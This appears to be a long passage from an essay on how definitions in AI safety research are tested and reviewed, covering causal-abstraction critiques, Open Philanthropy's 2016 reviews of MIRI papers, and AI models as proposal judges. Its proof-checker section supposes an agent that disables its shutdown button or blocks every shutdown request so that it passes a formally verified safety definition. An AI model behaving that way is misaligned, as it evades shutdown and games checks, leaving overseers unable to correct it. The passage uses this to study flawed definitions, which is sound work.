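The paper's abstract states the theorem as "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", but the fifth assumption limits it to networks and algorithms that already solve the same task. The narrower result is just as serious a problem for causal abstraction, because researchers need causal abstraction to tell apart different ways of solving the same task.

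### Experiments on untrained networks

The experiments went beyond the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. In the first task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, the match between the trained network and an algorithm that checks the two equalities separately became much worse in the third layer. Earlier researchers had taken such patterns as evidence of where a network keeps its variables. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues found a nearly perfect match in all three layers. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

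The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. Given a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. With a non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models do not learn the task even when fully trained.

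The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. One algorithm for the equality task stores the first vector, and no trained map got much above 50% accuracy on it. A non-linear map fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but stayed below 55% on the full set of 1.28 million. Five versions of the 410-million-parameter model differed only in their random starting points, and the search also failed for one of them.

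### Restricting the alignment map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along straight directions in the space of their activity. But a description can be true without a linear map, and Beckers and Halpern's definitions don't require one. There is also evidence that the hypothesis doesn't always hold. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and a linear search could miss such variables.

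A better argument for simple maps is that the description should be true of the network itself, not of the network together with the map. For example, a linear map can't test whether two vectors are equal. If swapping the value of an equality variable under such a map changes the output as the simple model predicts, the network probably did the comparison. This argument does follow from the concept being defined, but it supports maps that do little computation rather than linear maps in particular, and it doesn't determine how much computation is too much.

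A graded version would report the map's complexity along with its accuracy. Kosoy answered Shah similarly, by counting the bits needed to describe a utility function. The Pythia experiments suggest that complexity is informative. As the largest model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps became good enough, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. Researchers had already faced the same question, without settling it, for probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activity. Sutter and colleagues say that the results might incline one towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify this formally, and they recommend deciding case by case.

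Another reply is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map fairly well.

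Requiring the map to generalize to new inputs has the strongest connection to the target concept. If a network really contains a variable, a modest number of examples should be enough to locate it, and the same location should then work for other inputs. If the map is doing the task itself, it has to learn what to do with each new name. However, the formal definition would still be vacuous with this requirement added, because the map in the proof is already correct for every input. The requirement only constrains how researchers find a map, and they still have to decide how different the new inputs should be.

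None of these replies requires the high-level model to be simpler than the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit (a part of a network that performs some computation) counts as an interpretation of itself. This is harmless because the description is true, but it shows that causal abstraction only defines when a description is true, so researchers have to judge for themselves whether it is useful.

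### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), by an overlapping team, shows that linear maps aren't safe either, because a map can combine two unrelated directions in a network. Activity along one direction distinguishes two kinds of input, and pushing activity along the other changes the output. The map links them so that swapping activity along the first also pushes activity along the second.

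Their main example is carrying the one in addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so a one carries over to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing carries. If a network has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the network's answer from 91 to 81.

A toy network shows how the trick works. One of its values, d, is 1 if there is a carry and −1 if there isn't. Later layers add another value, s, to the answer, but s is 0 in every ordinary run. The network computes sums in some other way and never uses d. We can make a linear, reversible change of coordinates to d and s − 5d, which are 1 and −5 for 27 + 64. Swapping in the −1 from 18 + 11 while keeping the −5 gives s = −5 + 5 × (−1) = −10, so the output falls from 91 to 81. The network passes the test, although only the change of coordinates connects d to s. With 3.5 in place of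 5, the same swap would change the answer by 7, which no correct method of carrying would do.

Something similar happened when the language model Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers. Earlier researchers had failed to find a carry variable in it using rotations. Sutter and colleagues added only a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates, and the swaps then had strong effects of the predicted kind. But when they erased these two dimensions from the layer, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Erasing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems hardly to depend on the supposed variable, though the test isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same carry signal could also change answers by amounts other than 10.

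They also found a map under which the subject's gender controlled whether a Pythia model's next verb was singular or plural, so that "the woman" took "are". No competent model of English follows such a rule. When they examined the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the direction that distinguished the inputs also changed the output. In the two spurious cases, the direction that distinguished the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

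The paper proves that such maps exist whenever a layer has two suitable directions and the two kinds of input are far enough apart. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions. So restricting the map to linear functions makes the definition less permissive but not robust.

Requiring the network to use the variable in its ordinary runs would exclude these cases. This requirement follows directly from the target concept, because someone who says that a network carries the one is making a claim about how it normally adds, whereas a swap shows only what happens after an intervention. The requirement is hard to state formally. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as one that combines two "causally independent" directions, but they use this phrase informally and offer only conditions that they believe are generally sufficient for it. Right angles between the directions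 suggest a parasite feature but don't prove that there is one. In an earlier dispute over similar cases, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that a faithful variable can lie partly along directions that don't affect the output.

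## How referees, funders and forum readers judge definitions in practice

People found most of the flaws described so far by studying a definition closely, often for their own research. Other reviewers have less time or a different purpose. Conference referees get a finished paper and a form to fill in. Funders decide whether to pay for work that nobody has done yet, so they use past papers as a guide. Forum readers choose what interests them and can question the author in public. They caught the faulty proof about MEG but missed the fatal flaw in Harms's formula for power.

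Funders seldom publish the reports they rely on, but the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published some from 2016, when it was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. MIRI chose five of its recent papers and results, and eight outside academics and four technical advisers reviewed them. Only two people reviewed one result, which MIRI was keeping confidential. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

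The academics had to say how sound, novel, difficult and significant the results were, and whether others could build on them. The advisers also judged how much the work would help reduce risks from AI. The form had no direct question about whether a definition captured the concept behind it, but several reviewers raised the matter.

### The reviews of "uniform coherence"

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reports on a paper whose main result was a definition of good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is 7, because the answer is already fixed, but 1/10 is a more sensible probability for someone who can't compute the digit.

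The definition, "uniform coherence", applies to a program that revises its probabilities as it runs longer. The probabilities must approach values that obey the usual rules of probability, and they must also converge along any sequence of statements in which each implies the next. The paper proved that such a program exists.

One academic asked why anyone should care about those sequences. It is reasonable to require that the probability of a single statement settles down, but this referee saw no reason why a real decision-maker's probabilities should meet the stronger condition. No theorem in the paper could answer this objection, because it is about whether the condition is worth requiring. A second academic asked for evidence of fit, in the form of natural examples where the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't.

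One of the advisers doubted that the definition had much to do with safety, because it only restricts what a program does eventually. A program could assign probability 1 to a statement it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. It could even assign probability 1 to every statement for its first billion steps and still satisfy the definition, because changing a finite number of steps doesn't affect a limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect a system that has to act on its current beliefs.

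Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the lack of natural examples was a weakness and gave an example. Arithmetic has infinitely many standard axioms, and some older methods treat many of them as independent guesses. If each had a probability of 0.9, the chance that the first 100 were all true would be about 1 in 38,000, and the chance that all of them were true would be zero. These methods can't reason from the assumption that the axioms hold, whereas the new one can.

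They also disagreed about speed. The first academic pointed out that the paper's program takes a doubly exponential number of steps. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the tenth stage takes about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Soares replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so a program that finishes is progress. The academic was asking whether anyone could use the definition to make decisions, while Soares was asking whether theorists could build on it. A paper can meet one of these standards of usability and fail the other, so its authors should say which they are aiming for.

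### How far the reviewers disagreed

Another MIRI paper was about predicting the results of computations that may take arbitrarily long. Researchers usually judge a predictor by its regret, how much worse it does than the best predictor in some group. The paper argued that regret fails as a measure when results arrive too late, and proposed a different standard. The table compares the three reports on the paper.

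| Question | First academic | Second academic | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the usual measure break down? | Yes, trivially | Not convinced | Yes |
| How hard are the results? | A couple of weeks for an expert, or a month or two with correct proofs | A day or two for a good graduate student | Not very hard |
| Is there earlier work? | Yes, some of it on unbounded delays | None known on unbounded delays | Yes, on closely related problems |
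| Are the proofs sound? | Gaps in the main proof, probably repairable | Too loose to be sure | Reasonable, perhaps too complicated |

The first row matters most for the definition, because a new standard is needed only if the old one fails. The first academic gave a simple example in which the result of the nth prediction arrives after a delay of eⁿ steps. After a million steps, a predictor has seen only 13 results, so it can't tell which member of the group to follow. The second academic thought the paper's own example didn't justify abandoning regret, because the best predictor would still do well on average. The second academic also found one of the new definitions ambiguous, because it refers to a subsequence without specifying which one.

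The authors later posted clarifications of the main proof. Soares had written in advance that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He was less surprised by the lukewarm reception. He had given the paper an 8% chance of being called "good" by outside reviewers, and uniform coherence a 20% chance.

MIRI predicted that reviewers of its work would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that is right, an unimpressed reviewer is weak evidence against the work. But someone with a worthless definition could make the same prediction, so it gives a funder no reason to fund the work. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and said it had found no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having.

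### Difficulty and merit

The review form asked how long it would take someone else to get similar results. That is a sensible question about a proof, but it can mislead a reviewer judging a definition. In comments written before the reviews and included with Soares's reply, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people eventually use in safe AI will have very simple cores, and that reviewers who haven't struggled with the problem will think they could have had the ideas themselves. He compared these cores to the central idea of causal models, which is simple though many theorems about the models are hard.

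He also counted some failures as progress. The original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work", but it turned a vague worry about off switches into a problem people could work on. By that standard, a definition that fails on fit can still be worth publishing, as long as its failure helps people state the problem better.

In one case, reviewers doubted the relevance of difficult work. A MIRI paper described software that lets a proof system reason about its own proofs. Its outside referee estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. Open Philanthropy published reports from two advisers. One rated the work as fairly typical of AI safety research, and the other as less promising than usual, because they doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems.

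Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a definition for being simple, but useless definitions are often simple too. Reviewers can tell the useful ones from the useless ones only by looking at what follows from them, and much of that may not have been worked out when they write their reports.

### What changed the funder's decision

Open Philanthropy concluded in 2016 that most of the MIRI work it reviewed was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it would have recommended to help MIRI grow as fast as possible.

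Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money mostly for reasons other than the papers. It valued MIRI's early writing about AI risk, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved something for the time it had spent on the review. It was also unsure of its verdict on the papers because few people were clearly qualified to judge them. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. This could mean that the work takes years to understand, or that the people who spend years on a topic are those who already found it promising.

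A year later the grant rose to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons. First, an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had very positively reviewed logical induction, a newer MIRI result. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

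Logical induction grew out of the two papers that the referees had been unenthusiastic about. According to Soares, neither was very interesting alone. One gave a way to respect logical relationships between statements, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. The obvious methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction.

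"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices satisfy the definition if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This one condition implies that the probabilities respect both logical relationships and patterns, and that they have many other properties people expect of good reasoning. The definition therefore comes much closer to passing Wentworth's acid test than one that simply lists the desired properties. The referees had judged the two papers separately, so they had little chance to see why the conflict between the papers mattered.

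The announcement describes the new reviewer's reputation but not their arguments, so it is unclear whether the definition, the theorems or the prospects for later work impressed the reviewer.

### Whether a definition needs experiments

Funders also have to decide whether to support researchers who run no experiments. Altair defended such work in *Agent foundations*, and an anonymous reader wrote a reply longer than the essay.

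Agents exist in the real world, but Altair studies them almost entirely by trying to state and prove theorems. He finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. The powerful agents that worry him don't exist yet, and in his view current AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks people already have enough experience of agents and mainly need to understand that experience better. He compares this to the theory of computation, which people could have worked out in Charles Babbage's time without knowing about transistors. Similarly, cosmologists have a precise theory of the early universe even though they can't intervene in it.

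The critic replied that two kinds of somewhat agent-like systems are available now, humans and current AI models, and that the models are cheap to experiment on. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first powerful AI systems, which may well be untidy too. The critic quoted Soares, who expects the first minds people build to be a tangle with no clearly separate goal. Definitions alone also can't settle how far a given system behaves like an agent, because that is partly a question of fact.

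The critic's other main argument was that computation is an unrepresentative example, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. For every simple model that captures a complicated system, many similar ones fail, and only testing them against the world shows which ones work. Most attempts to make an intuitive idea precise may never produce a definition as neat as that of computation.

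The reader aysja answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thinking before experiment, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, and information theory. Aysja argued that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a low success rate counts against both methods, and that each method should be judged by the value of its successes as well as their frequency. Aysja thought such concepts accounted for a very large share of scientific progress. The critic replied that these ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested them, corrected them and threw out the bad ones.

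These two positions are compatible. Einstein's thought experiments came before the measurements, so the history supports starting without experiments as long as they follow later. Altair made a similar point in the comments. By "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality, and he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world. After a little over three years of work, he didn't yet have a theory that made claims strong enough to test, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. The remaining disagreement is about how long a funder should wait and what would show in the meantime that the work is going well.

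One possible sign of a good definition is that it turns out to be equivalent to others that look very different, as happened in the theory of computation. Two readers corrected Altair's history of that field, pointing out that Alan Turing's 1936 definition was meant to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to help build better computers. Its early support came from mathematical argument rather than laboratory experiments. Alonzo Church had reached a very different-looking definition in the same year, and Turing proved that the two cover exactly the same functions. Definitions of agency haven't converged like this, and those by Orseau and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues classify AlphaGo's policy network differently. So the comparison with computation describes what Altair hopes to find, but isn't yet evidence that he will find it.

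Cole Wyeth, another mathematician in the discussion, gave an example of theory leading to an experiment. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that favours patterns a short program could produce. Wyeth had predicted that language models would approximate it reasonably well from examples in their prompts, without extra training, and reported that they apparently do. He called the connection very loose.

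Researchers can test a definition experimentally without a trained network. Gillen's computer search produced violations of the resampling theorem before anyone found the mistake in its proof. Such checks take a day or so, and researchers can run them long before a theory yields predictions about AI.

### What a proof checker confirms

AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, and a proof checker such as Lean can do part of a referee's job by verifying each step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean would have rejected the invalid step in the resampling proof and the first argument for MEG's lower bound. But it would have accepted Harms's formula, which is valid even though it has the wrong incentives.

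Suppose a developer defines a safe agent as one that stops in every run in which someone presses the shutdown button. An AI system then designs an agent and proves that it satisfies this definition. The proof could be correct even if the agent's first action is to disable the button. Nobody can then press it, and a statement about every run with a button press is automatically true if there are no such runs.

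The conventions of a formal language can create similar gaps. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that division always gives an answer. Suppose the developer instead divides the number of shutdown requests an agent ignores by the number it receives, and requires the result to be below 0.01. An agent that blocks every request receives none and ignores none, so its score is 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, and it passes. A reader who knows only ordinary arithmetic could study the definition carefully and miss this flaw.

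The developer can guard against this by asking for more theorems. One could state that people can press the button in some run, and another that a specific agent known to disable its button does not satisfy the definition. Lean can verify both, and a reviewer may find them easier to judge than the definition. People still have to choose the cases and read their formal statements. Passing known cases is also little evidence of robustness against a system that looks for new ones.

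If AI systems produce proofs much faster than people can read definitions, reviewers will spend more of their time reading definitions. They also have to read every earlier definition that a new one uses, since an error in any of them can change what the final theorem means.

### AI models as judges of research proposals

AI models might eventually take over some of this judging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

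At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

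The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The others scored from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs scores between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from luck. Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48% at a low effort setting and 60% at the highest.

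Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

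A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. That is very little time to find a counterexample to a definition, though it may be enough to notice that an experiment lacks a comparison group.

The test provides little evidence about definitions, because every proposal was for an experiment. It also measures agreement with experts, who can all be wrong. A model that perfectly imitated the early readers of Harms's formula would have missed the flaw they missed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from human reviewers' scores, which referees gave to conference papers for soundness.

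Models do much better when the task has a built-in score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how well they chose experiments, while a separate program did the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem.

Part of reviewing a definition can be turned into a task of this kind. A model could search for the policy that scores highest on a proposed measure of corrigibility, and people could then judge whether that policy is corrigible. This kind of search would have exposed the flaw in Harms's formula.
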